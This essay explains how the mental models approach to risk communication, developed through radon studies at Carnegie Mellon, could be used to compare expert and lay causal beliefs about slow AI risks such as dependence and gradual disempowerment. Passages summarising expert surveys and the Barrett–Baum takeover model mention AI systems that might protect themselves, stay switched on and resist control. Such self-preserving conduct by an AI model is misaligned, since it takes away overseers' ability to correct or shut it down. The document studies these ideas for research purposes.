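# Comparing expert and public causal beliefs about AI risk with the mental models approach

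## What the mental models approach is and where it came from

The mental models approach is a method for working out what to tell people about a risk. Researchers diagram what specialists know about a hazard's causes and effects, hold open-ended interviews about it with members of the intended audience, and compare the two. They then write with attention to which causes people already understand, which they never mention, and which they have wrong. A group at Carnegie Mellon University developed the method around 1990, with radon gas in homes as an early case.

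Some risks that people associate with artificial intelligence would develop without a distinct event. Dependence means that people or institutions can no longer easily do without AI or check its work. Lost leverage means that people have less power over firms and states because those firms and states have less need of human work, taxes or consent. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and state step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover.

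With changes like these, people have little to go on except their own idea of how things work. Ann Bostrom, who helped develop the method, noted in a review of the field that people judge how often something happens partly by how easily they can remember or imagine it (Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*). Regular news coverage makes events easy to remember. A reactor accident has a date and photographs, but there are none for a town hall's slow loss of the staff who could check its software's decisions. Whether residents see a problem there depends on whether they connect the missing staff with something they care about. An opinion poll can record that they feel uneasy about AI, but to learn whether they make that connection, researchers have to ask them to explain how they think AI works.

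### The basic terms

A mental model is the set of beliefs a person uses to explain and predict how something works. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, a 2021 psychology paper, adds that these beliefs are causal, tend to change, and can be incomplete or wrong because they simplify reality. A person may hold them without putting them into words.

An influence diagram represents factors, decisions and outcomes as nodes, joined by arrows called links that show what influences what. A simple diagram for radon would be radon in the soil under a house → radon in the indoor air → chance of lung cancer.

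The expert model is an influence diagram that summarises what specialists know about a risk and the decisions it bears on. It usually draws on several sciences, so no single specialist needs to know all of it. The lay model consists of the intended audience's beliefs, drawn or coded so that researchers can compare them with the expert model. Referring to a single lay model is a simplification, since audiences differ a good deal. Bostrom cites a radon survey from the early 1990s in which 39% of people in Georgia had never heard of the gas. The share was 31% among white residents and 60% among others.

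A gap is a node or link in the expert model that lay people do not mention or do not know. For example, people interviewed about childhood vaccination described immunity as something the vaccinated child has and left out herd immunity, the protection a whole community gains once most of its members are vaccinated. The example comes from *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013), a guide to the method's interviews and surveys.

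A misconception is a lay belief that contradicts the expert model used as the standard, but such a contradiction can also be an honest disagreement. Some people say that they can feel the electric fields when they walk under a power line. Very strong fields do produce a physical sensation, but hardly anyone meets fields that strong in daily life, and Bostrom concluded, with some hesitation, that this was probably a misconception. Branden Johnson, a risk communication researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency, was more sceptical of the whole practice of judging lay beliefs against expert ones. Johnson (1993) observed in *Advancing Understanding of Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception* that the hazards over which public ignorance upsets experts most are often those about which the experts themselves are least certain, such as nuclear power and chemical wastes. His objection applies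 more strongly to slow AI risks than to radon, where the physics was settled.

### How a group at Carnegie Mellon arrived at it

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, another of the developers, describes the history of risk communication as a series of stages that agencies and companies tend to go through, each with a hopeful slogan. The first slogan in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) is "All we have to do is get the numbers right". When silence breeds suspicion, the experts hand over the numbers, and when the numbers confuse people, the experts explain them. Fischhoff admits that the scheme is speculative, since nobody had documented the history systematically, but the mental models approach fits fairly clearly into the explaining stage, as a way to work out what needs explaining.

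Jon Merz, a younger member of the Carnegie Mellon project, had taken a stricter approach. He modelled a patient's decision whether to have a carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear the artery in the neck, and calculated how much learning about each side effect would change the value of the patient's choice. Only a few of the many side effects made any practical difference, so a physician should above all make sure that the patient understands those few. Fischhoff pointed out that the calculation assumes people know nothing to begin with and can stop learning once they have a handful of estimates. Those assumptions may be adequate for an unfamiliar operation, but they fail for people who already have ideas about a hazard, or who mainly want to know how it works because they follow a public debate or live near a plant.

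Carnegie Mellon received a $1.3 million federal grant in 1987 to set up a programme on risk perception and communication, according to an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, and the National Science Foundation gave the project its core support. The group had an unusual mix of people, and *Risk Communication* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2002), the handbook that sets out the finished method, lists their fields. Fischhoff, Greg Fischer and Emilie Roth came from psychology, Lester Lave from economics, and M. Granger Morgan and Indira Nair from natural science and engineering. Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, who later co-wrote the handbook, were among the doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows.

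They objected to the ordinary way of producing a leaflet. An agency would ask a radiation physicist what the public should know about radon, have a public relations firm package the answer, and perhaps measure the leaflet's effect afterwards. Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, wrote that this procedure leaves out both the existing beliefs through which people will interpret anything new and the minimum information they need to make the choice in front of them. The handbook's chapter on the method (*Our Mental Models Approach*) adds that communicators who follow this routine tend to blame the audience when a message fails, and that officials give less information the next time to an audience they have written off as irrational.

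The group also had evidence that professional judgment is a poor substitute for testing a message on people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had commissioned three leading specialists to advise plant managers on how to compare one risk with another, and the resulting manual ended with 14 sample texts, some meant as good examples and some as bad. Carnegie Mellon researchers asked several samples of Americans to rate the texts and found no correlation between the ratings and the manual's predictions. Morgan thought the specialists had read the literature carefully and did not blame them. He concluded that nobody could yet use the literature to predict how people would react.

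### The radon interviews

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can build up inside houses, where breathing it raises the risk of lung cancer. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. Polls from about the same time found the public far less concerned about radon and much more concerned about chemical waste. In *Characterizing Mental Models of Hazardous Processes* (1992), Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan studied what lay behind such differences and used radon to present the mental models approach.

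The first interviews went badly. The researchers sent engineering graduate students with tape recorders to talk to a few friends, but within minutes most of the friends had realized that the student knew a lot about radon and started asking the questions themselves. The group then hired a public health nurse and trained her to add nothing of her own. She repeated what people had said and asked for more, much as the early chatbot Eliza turned its users' remarks into questions.

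Two wrong beliefs stand out in accounts of the radon work. Some people thought that exposure came mainly from industrial or mining waste, such as uranium mill tailings, when for most people the source is gas from the soil. Another belief was that radon contaminates a house permanently. Morgan estimated that about a third of Americans believed this, though he cited no survey. He considered the belief reasonable. People had heard of long-lasting radioactive materials and of land spoiled by pesticides, and nobody had told them that radon's decay products are so short-lived that the problem soon goes away once the gas stops coming in.

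The belief that radon contamination is permanent mattered most for what a householder would do. The EPA's first brochure urged people to measure the radon in their homes. For someone who believes that nothing can remove radon, little changes if the test finds none, but if it finds a lot, the owner has a problem they cannot fix and must one day either disclose to a buyer or conceal. Morgan thought that many householders may quite rationally have concluded that it was better not to test. A better account of radon's dangers would not have helped them, and might have given them one more reason not to find out. They were missing one link in the diagram, from repairing the house to a lower level of radon. The EPA had mailed out hundreds of thousands of copies of the brochure without knowing that people believed radon could not be removed. The Carnegie Mellon group briefed the agency at length before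 it issued a second version, which Morgan considered much better.

The group then designed its own radon brochures. *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) compared them with the EPA's, and a companion paper, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994), tested them on readers. By the time of the 2002 handbook, the group had also worked on power lines, climate change, nuclear energy sources in spacecraft and HIV. The handbook's preface advises readers to treat it as a field guide rather than a cookbook, because each new hazard had forced the group to change something.

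### The steps

In the order of the handbook's chapters, the work runs as follows.

1. **Expert model.** Researchers review the literature, consult specialists about the decisions that the audience faces, and draw the result as an influence diagram.
2. **Open interviews.** They let a small number of lay people explain the hazard in their own words, and then compare what they heard with the expert model.
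3. **Confirmatory survey.** They turn the beliefs from the interviews into a structured questionnaire and give it to a larger sample, to measure how common each belief is.
4. **Drafting.** They write a communication that fills the common gaps and corrects the common misconceptions, in words that the interviewees themselves used or understood.
5. **Testing.** They try the draft on members of the audience and revise it, usually more than once.

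Sources differ in how many steps they list. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom have four, because they treat the interviews and the survey together as the study of how lay people decide. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, has five but divides the work differently. It splits the expert model into finding the science and drawing the model, makes the comparison a separate step, and does not list the survey.

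Researchers who skip the survey may write a brochure to correct a belief that few people hold. In an early interview about power lines, one person said that radiation leaks out of the nuclear plant, travels along the wires and drips off onto people. The researchers thought they had a serious problem until later studies showed that hardly anyone else believed this.

The comparison can also show that the experts have missed something. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study in Kenya of why farmers would not use a disinfectant dip that makes poultry carcasses safer to eat. The food safety experts had not known that customers feared the chemical and did not want to buy treated birds. In such cases, the researchers add the missing factor to the expert model.

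### How it differs from asking people how worried they are

Most research on public views of risk uses ratings. In one influential line of studies, which Fischhoff and the psychologist Paul Slovic helped to start in the 1970s, participants rate many hazards on many scales, and statistical analysis reduces the answers to two or three dimensions. These include familiarity (how voluntary, well-known and controllable a hazard seems) and dread (how potentially catastrophic and threatening to future generations it seems). The dimensions predict fairly well how risky people will judge something to be, but they don't show what people think the hazard does or how it does it.

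Ratings also depend on the list the researcher supplies. In the poll that found the public so preoccupied with hazardous waste, respondents received a long list of alarming items and rated how serious each one was. Fischer and colleagues later gave people seven minutes to write down as many risks as they could. In the pilot, people listed losing their jobs, failed relationships and eternal damnation. The researchers narrowed the question to health, safety and the environment, and even then respondents named traditional pollutants more often than exotic ones (21% against 13%).

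Of the hazards the group studied, climate change is the most like a slow AI risk, and it best shows what a rating can miss. In interviews in the early 1990s, people regarded global warming as bad and highly likely, and many thought it had already begun, so a worry score would have been high. Yet the same people confused warming with the hole in the ozone layer, blamed aerosol spray cans along with cars and factories, and seldom connected the problem specifically with carbon dioxide or energy use. The group then surveyed 177 well-educated lay people, most of whom did not understand that burning fossil fuels is the main source of the added carbon dioxide. Such mistakes matter for policy because someone who blames spray cans may support getting rid of them and expect a large benefit that will not come.

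Whether people's causal beliefs shape their attitudes is a separate empirical question. Johnson complained in 1993 that nobody had explicitly tested how mental models affect perceived risk. Later work provides part of the answer. The M-Tool paper cites research on climate change in which the cause people perceived predicted the policy they preferred. But as Bostrom concedes, a causal account cannot rank dangers. Two hazards may both have a clear path to harm while one is a thousand times more likely, and a study of mental models will not reveal which of them worries people more.

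Suppose two people each rate their concern about dependence on AI at eight out of ten. One thinks dependence comes from users growing lazy, and the other thinks it comes from employers dismissing everyone able to do the work by hand. The first will probably want schools to teach better habits, and the second may want a rule that keeps trained staff in place. A survey would record the same score for both, and only an interview in which each explains how dependence comes about would show how their beliefs differ.

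## Choosing the decisions, the audience and the experts

Researchers have to decide whose choice they want to inform before they can find out what people misunderstand about slow AI change. Specialists could list many factors that affect dependence on AI, from chip prices to school curricula. Lay people would mention few of them, but most of those omissions would do no harm. A fact belongs in the expert model only if learning it could change what someone in the audience does. For example, a householder with radon needs to know that repairs work, but not that radon is a noble gas.

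Merz's calculation for carotid surgery applied this rule strictly. Nobody has the probabilities to do the same for slow AI risks, but researchers can still ask which option a fact would favour, and they should leave the fact out if they can't name one.

### Four decisions about slow AI change

A benefits officer in a town hall might have software that can draft her decisions on claims. She can let it draft everything, do some cases by hand, or check each draft against the file. She would care how quickly her skill fades without practice, and whether her employer will hold her responsible for an error she failed to catch. A few firms own the leading AI models, which may matter a great deal to the country but will not change how she handles her next claim.

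A parent who sets rules for homework needs to know some of the same psychology, such as which skills a child has to practise before using AI for help. The parent also needs to know what other families do, because a ban disadvantages a child more when the rest of the class uses AI. A school that sets one rule for everybody does not need to know this, so parents and schools need slightly different diagrams.

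A union's negotiators can ask for higher pay, for retraining, or for a clause that keeps a minimum number of people able to do the work without AI. If the employer will need the members less in five years, the union has reason to use its leverage now and to prefer promises it can still enforce later. The diagram for a union therefore has to include how fast the employer's need for its members is falling.

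Voters choose from options that other people wrote. Facts matter to that choice when they connect a policy to a cause. For example, whether a staffing rule deserves support depends on whether a council can still check its software after its last trained officer leaves.

Researchers developed the method around private choices, such as whether to test a house for radon. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) discusses how to adapt it to public decisions about emerging technologies, and a vote on AI policy is one such decision.

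### When one person's choice barely counts

The benefits officer largely controls what happens to her own skill, but a single voter has almost no control over the result of a vote. With N other voters, each equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie that one more ballot would break is about √(2/(πN)). That is roughly one in 56 in a union of 2,000 members and one in 5,600 in a country with 20 million voters. The chance is usually lower still, because few real elections are so evenly balanced. Merz values a fact only by how much it improves the outcome, so by that measure almost no fact about AI and political power would be worth telling a single voter.

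Researchers can ask whether a town, a union or an electorate that knew such a fact would choose differently, and keep the fact if so. This makes sense only if beliefs about causes affect which policies people support. The climate research gives some evidence that they do, but it showed only a correlation between perceived causes and preferred policies, and some people may settle on a policy first and then find a cause to suit it.

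Judging by the group's choice also brings in facts about acting together, such as who decides, when the decision becomes hard to reverse, and how many others would have to agree. Bostrom warned that people who learn how serious a risk is without learning how to control it may worry to no purpose. Health researchers have also found it useful to consider the opposite error, in which people know the remedy but not the danger and grow complacent. A diagram of lost leverage that included no decisions would risk causing needless worry on a large scale.

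Expert judgments about responsibility are a reason not to write for individuals and advise them to use AI less. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts who was most vulnerable to each of 24 risks and who was most responsible for dealing with it. For most risks, the median rating of affected members of the public was 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability but only 2 or 3 for responsibility. One participant argued that these people lack the leverage to reduce the risks and that holding them responsible misplaces accountability.

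For *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors of people exposed*, Pui, Nicol and colleagues (2017) interviewed 30 workers in British Columbia who regularly breathed diesel exhaust. The researchers accepted at most four people per workplace and six per occupation, so that bus drivers or ferry engineers would not dominate the results. None of the 28 who answered a question about safety training had received any that dealt with diesel. The workers protected themselves mostly by knowing where the fumes were and keeping away. Safety agencies also recommend cleaner engines and extractor hoses, but employers usually buy those. Researchers who want to change the engines would therefore have to interview managers too, and a study of dependence on AI may likewise need to include the people who buy the software.

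A team has finished choosing the decision when it can write one sentence that names who decides, between which options and by when. Teams with two audiences should write two such sentences and expect to need two diagrams.

### Picking the experts

No single discipline covers slow AI risk, so a team can start with a rough list of the claims the decision depends on and look for people who study each one. For the benefits office, the list might look like this.

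| Claim | Who studies it | Who might dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Software can handle claims well enough to replace officers | Machine learning researchers | Engineers who run such systems in town halls |
| Employers then let trained staff go | Labour economists | Managers and union researchers |
| People who stop doing a task lose the ability to check it | Psychologists | Staff who returned to the task after a long gap |
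| A state that needs people's work and taxes less pays them less attention | Political scientists | Historians of protest |

The right-hand column matters because scientists' backgrounds affect how risky they judge things to be. Bostrom cites a study in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than scientists in other fields did, and university scientists saw greater risks than scientists who worked as business consultants. If a team recruits all its experts from one kind of employer, it may mistake that employer's outlook for knowledge. For each claim, the team should recruit at least two specialists who work in different places and one person who doubts the claim. Recruitment can stop when further conversations bring up no new factor or objection.

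Entry rules also affect who is on an expert panel. To join the panel of Saeri and colleagues, people needed two years in a relevant AI role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. This rule is sensible for a survey about AI risk, but it excludes a political scientist who has spent a career studying how states treat taxpayers, unless they have also worked on AI. The panel was strongest on technical and regulatory subjects. Of its 272 members, 163 claimed expertise in AI systems' lack of transparency and 51 in the devaluation of human effort. The breakdown of participants covers region, employer, gender and risk area but not academic discipline, so a reader can't tell how many were economists.

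Teams can interview their experts or read what they have published, and Pui and colleagues give an example of each. Researchers studying flood preparedness asked US Army Corps engineers much the same questions as they asked the public. Others, who wanted to know what people needed to hear about wildland fires, drew the expert view from an extensive literature review. Pui's team had little money and used the literature, with three specialists helping to write the questions. Halfway through the interviews, the specialists suggested asking whether workers knew their actual level of exposure. Fourteen of the remaining 15 did not, and the other quoted 27.68 parts per million but did not know which substance the figure referred to. The question was useful, but half the sample had already been interviewed without it. Specialists who see the questions in a few trial interviews can catch such omissions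 earlier.

For slow AI risk, it is best to read published work first and then interview experts about how the fields connect. Anyone can check published work on whether people keep a skill or why firms cut staff, and using it takes little effort. But few psychologists write about municipal staffing, and papers on what AI systems can do go out of date quickly. Interviews are better for learning how a finding in one field applies to another, as long as the interviewer asks each expert to say where their own knowledge ends.

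### What AI experts disagree about

Experts disagree about what sort of thing AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who work on AI and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers fell into two clusters. One view was that AI is a controllable tool without goals of its own, and people who held it also tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other was that AI is an agent that may come to protect itself and resist control. Academics gave an average rating of 2.93 to the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while safety researchers gave it 1.29. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them had taken part in the fellowship that funded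 the survey.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Johnson found mixed results in research on nuclear power. In about half the studies, people who knew more facts were more favourable to nuclear power, while in the others knowledge made no difference or the opponents knew more. Field's respondents also read one of four short texts about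 AI, which hardly changed their opinions.

The dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent may matter less than it seems when the risk is dependence. A council can turn off its software at any time and still have nobody left who can process the claims. An expert who regards AI as a mere tool can accept this link between using AI and losing the ability to work without it as readily as one who fears that AI will resist its operators. One of Field's respondents went further and named as the top misconception the idea that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that accumulate slowly.

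Saeri and colleagues did more to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the other participants' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

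The experts rated several of the structural risks high. On average, they estimated an 18% chance (95% interval 12% to 25%) of catastrophe from power centralization, in which power and resources concentrate among those who control AI, and 11% even with precautions. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a comparable political disaster such as authoritarian lock-in. The panel members have no record as forecasters, and they rated only their own subjects, which they may worry about more than most people do. They thought the risk persists mainly because of economies of scale and because commercial and political power reinforce each other.

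Overreliance on AI, the category closest to dependence, ranked much lower. It was eighth among the risks that experts named as their top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's expertise may stand out more, or that experts care about something the severity scale does not capture. They acknowledge that the scale's thresholds are easier to picture for an attack than for a gradual social shift. A five-year limit also tends to understate harms that take twenty years to develop, so the low rank is weak evidence that dependence is harmless.

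The study is most useful to someone drawing an influence diagram because it shows what kinds of disagreement the diagram can represent. Better evidence could in principle settle who is exposed to a risk, but not who ought to bear responsibility, which depends on how one weighs near and distant causes. An influence diagram can include a claim about exposure as a link, but it can't represent a claim about duty. A lay person who assigns responsibility differently from the experts has not made a factual error. The experts also diverged sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were.

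In August 2026, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputed the causal links in two accounts of slow AI catastrophe from the previous year. One was the paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that introduced gradual disempowerment, and the other was a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance of this kind, and argues that countries with different institutions will diverge. The European Union's labour protections, for example, may soften the shock there. Dependence on AI also creates support for it, since people who earn their living from AI will want more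 of it.

Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that some countries may still end in disempowerment. The harder question is whether resistance can work once employers and governments no longer need the people who resist. The screenwriters had power because they could withhold their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will weaken that kind of power, and they expect an AI-equipped security apparatus to contain any revolt. Past strikes cannot answer this question, because in all of them employers still needed some workers.

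Suppose a lay interviewee says, "People would never put up with it." Researchers whose expert model follows Kulveit and colleagues would record this as a misconception. If their model included Jedlička's links, they would record it as one of those links.

### Who says the experts are right?

Critics object that the approach seems to assume that experts are correct and that the public lacks their knowledge, which they call the deficit problem. Johnson argued that if experts know everything important and conflict comes from lay ignorance, officials can only leave the matter to experts or teach the public until it agrees with them. He rejected the assumption because ignorance takes several forms and cannot be measured on one scale. People can be wrong about something, overlook it as irrelevant, or treat it as a subject they should not raise, and experts do all of this too. An expert panel on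 the benefits office might never consider whether claimants want to speak to a person, because nobody on it thinks of that as a risk.

Johnson drew on the sociologist Brian Wynne, who had written about sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident. Farmers know how much conditions vary from one patch of land to the next, which can make them doubt a scientist's general statement. Johnson thought it was a mistake to treat such doubts as simply wrong.

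Bostrom granted much of this, although she had helped to develop the method. She noted that experts disagree even about how to define risk, since someone who looks at the worst possible outcome may reach different conclusions from someone who averages over all outcomes. She also reported Wynne's point that expert analyses contain informal assumptions about how people and institutions behave. A diagram of how a society loses its leverage to AI consists mostly of such assumptions, and nobody has yet observed the whole process.

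The critics represent the approach fairly. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a 2021 paper, describes the aim of the approach as bringing the audience's understanding closer to that of experts.

Defenders of the approach can point out that older ways of communicating risk were worse. *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* (2011) notes that earlier frameworks assumed an audience that knew nothing and needed only numbers. Starting from people's own beliefs answers the charge of contempt, but it does not settle which experts to follow. Researchers can also use the comparison to correct the experts, as in the Kenyan poultry study, provided they treat a lay belief missing from their diagram as a possible discovery. Pui's team added new categories whenever a worker's answer did not fit, but still judged the answers against the scientific literature.

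Another defence is that people must often choose before the experts agree. *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* (2022) makes this case for COVID-19, when health authorities had to inform the public without a scientific consensus. Town halls are in a similar position with AI, since they will buy software whether or not the specialists agree. This is a good reason to interview people about AI now, but not to mark their answers against a single expert diagram.

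Bostrom's best reply is that specialists usually predict risky processes far more reliably than uninformed people, which is why most people leave reactors and car repairs to them. This is convincing where specialists have seen the outcome many times, but much less so for the last claim in the table above, about how a state would treat people it no longer needs. Researchers therefore have to decide how much authority the expert model has for each causal link separately.

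### Three ways to set the standard

**A common core.** The team keeps only the links that every school of experts accepts. This suits a first study, a small budget or a short leaflet, and it works when the decision does not depend on the disputed links. The benefits officer does not need to settle the disagreement between Jedlička and Kulveit to decide whether to keep practising. But the core may leave out whatever made the subject worrying. To check, the team can put the disputed links back and see whether any option looks better or worse. If one does, the core is too small for that decision.

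**Parallel diagrams.** The team draws one diagram for each rival school and has members of that school check it. This suits cases where the schools disagree about the whole causal process and the audience has to choose between policies that depend on the answer, as voters and legislators often do. If resistance normally slows the loss of leverage, protecting the right to strike may be enough, but if it normally fails, they may want limits on replacement before the loss begins. Parallel diagrams double the work of coding, and the same interviews will produce different scores against each. They can also make a school with three supporters look as well supported as one with three hundred, so the team should state how much support each has.

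**Labelled links.** The team draws one diagram and marks each arrow with the strength of its support. Three grades are enough for most purposes: experts have observed the effect repeatedly, observed it in similar cases, or only argued for it. This method suits a long causal chain that spans several disciplines and has individual links that experts disagree about. It also suits an audience that can act on uncertain information, such as a union's negotiators or a school board. At least two experts should grade each link independently. When a lay person contradicts a link in the lowest grade, the coder should record a disagreement rather than a misconception.

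Labelled links are the best starting point for dependence and lost leverage, because the chain runs from claims that researchers can test in a workplace to claims about states that nobody can test yet. A team that also wants to inform voters can add a parallel diagram for the political part. The team should put its chosen standard in writing before the first lay interview, because researchers who choose after hearing the answers can pick a standard that makes the public look more or less knowledgeable.

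## Drawing the expert diagram of dependence and lost leverage

Once a team has chosen its decision, experts and standard, it can start to draw. The handbook's chapter on this step, *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, treats drawing as creative work because it forces experts to think systematically about how the parts of their field connect. The experts may also change the list of decisions, since they know of remedies the team doesn't.

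### What the shapes and arrows mean

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to summarise uncertain choices in a form that experts and decision makers could both use. A rectangle marks a decision node, something the audience can choose. An oval or rounded box marks a chance node, something the audience cannot choose and may not know, such as next year's price of software. A diamond often marks the outcome node, which is what the audience ultimately cares about.

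An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change the likely values of B, even if everything else pointing to B stayed the same. It doesn't show how large the effect is, how long it takes, or whether A raises or lowers B, and B may have other causes. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. If a diagram has no arrow from the price of AI to an officer's skill, its makers are claiming that price affects skill only through the factors drawn between them. If B is a decision node, an arrow from A instead means that people know A when they choose B.

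*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) models a sudden AI risk, in which a system improves itself, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a catastrophe. It uses influence diagrams for the interventions, such as review boards for risky research, and connects them to a fault tree, in which true-or-false conditions combine to produce one final event. Six conditions must all hold before the catastrophe occurs. A fault tree suits a takeover, but a slow loss of leverage has no single moment at which "people have lost their leverage" changes from false to true. An influence diagram can instead contain quantities that change by degrees.

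### Building a first draft

In the handbook's assembly method, a team builds a diagram by listing all the relevant factors and then working out how they are related. In its exposure-to-effects method, the team starts from a template of how the hazard reaches people and harms them, and fills in the details. Vonken, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025), in *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance*, combined the two. They fixed the order in advance as causes, consequences and actions, and assembled factors freely within each group. They wrote their first draft from the web pages of a Dutch public health institute and the European disease control agency, so they had something to show the experts at the first meeting.

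Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom note that the key concepts in an expert model usually cover exposure, effects and mitigation, and this template works well for dependence. In the benefits office, exposure means handing claims over to the software. The effects are that officers get less practice and then become less skilled. Mitigation might be a rule that officers still decide some claims themselves.

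The template does not fit lost leverage well, because the people harmed may never have been exposed to AI. A warehouse worker who has never used AI can lose bargaining power because his employer could replace him with it. It is better here to assemble the diagram from individual factors. A team might write strikes, payroll tax, staff shortages, lobbying and elections on cards, merge the duplicates, and remove any card that would not affect a choice. For each remaining pair, the team asks whether changing one factor would directly change the other. Twelve cards give 132 possible arrows, counting each direction separately, so most of the answers have to be no for the diagram to be readable.

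When experts come from different fields, it helps to interview them separately first. *Causal Approach to Determining the Environmental Risks of Seabed Mining* describes a project that did this outside the mental models tradition. Each expert mapped causes and effects in an interview, the researchers merged the maps, and the experts reviewed the combined version repeatedly until they were satisfied with its structure. For slow AI change, separate maps would show where an economist and a political scientist drew different arrows before either had heard the other's opinion. The interviews for *Communicating Arsenic's Risks* also included officials from environmental and health agencies, who may know better than scientists what an agency can do.

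### Reviewing the draft and knowing when to stop

Vonken's team showed its draft model to three specialists, in hospital infection control, orthopaedic infections and methods of fighting resistance. The infection control specialist suggested causes related to patients, and the expert on fighting resistance added solutions such as vaccinating hospital staff. All three said the model was a good representation. Their agreement is useful evidence for the individual factors but weaker evidence for the structure, because the researchers had supplied the order of causes, consequences and actions and had shown the experts three sample diagrams.

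The researchers had also told the experts that the model should show what orthopaedic staff perceive. This blurs the difference between an expert model and a lay one. A team should instead ask its experts what happens and why.

Reviewers can easily approve a finished diagram without examining it closely, so the questions should make them work through it. The team can ask each expert which arrow they would delete first, or ask them to tell a realistic story that follows the arrows from start to finish. If the story needs a step the diagram lacks, a node is missing. The team can also add one arrow it believes is wrong and see whether anyone objects, as long as it tells the reviewers afterwards.

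Published research provides another check. Vonken and colleagues compared the answers to their questionnaire with earlier studies and added three causes to their list, including patients' demands for antibiotics and advertising by drug companies. They kept adding studies until no new themes appeared.

The diagram is done when reviewers from different fields stop asking for new nodes or arrows, and when every node lies on a path from something the audience can do to something it cares about. A team member should also be able to read each arrow as a sentence containing "because." Experts can all agree on a link that nobody has tested, so the diagram still needs the evidence grades. During the 2005 threat of an influenza pandemic, for example, specialists recommended hand washing and face masks because vaccines would probably not be ready in time, but they had no evidence of how well people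 would manage to follow the advice.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people might lose their leverage. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system rebels.

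**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Workers earn money and spend it on what they want, so production broadly follows human wishes. Employers have strong reasons to replace those workers once AI can do the job. Human expertise takes years to develop, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent requirements for AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

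The resulting loss can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people grow richer through investments or state payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the absolute case, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become hard to afford. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so several years of good wages would not disprove the argument.

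Culture has always needed people to pass it on. Harmful ideas and customs could spread, but a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. That limit weakens once AI systems can produce, select and transmit culture. The paper's early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included this text. Other companies' models then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues concede that Sydney did little actual harm.

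*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper, extends this part of the argument. People notice when they cannot find work, but they may not experience a change in their culture as a loss, because culture shapes what they want. Sahoo concludes that protections have to be in place before AI products spread, because people may not complain afterwards. The paper is conceptual and has no data, and its reasoning is hard to test because we would expect users to be satisfied whether or not the claim is true.

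Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and work in government offices, and this need has pushed them to provide schooling and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly for this pattern, and South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies whose investment in education helped bring about democracy. They contrast these with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order, which a fully automated force might never do.

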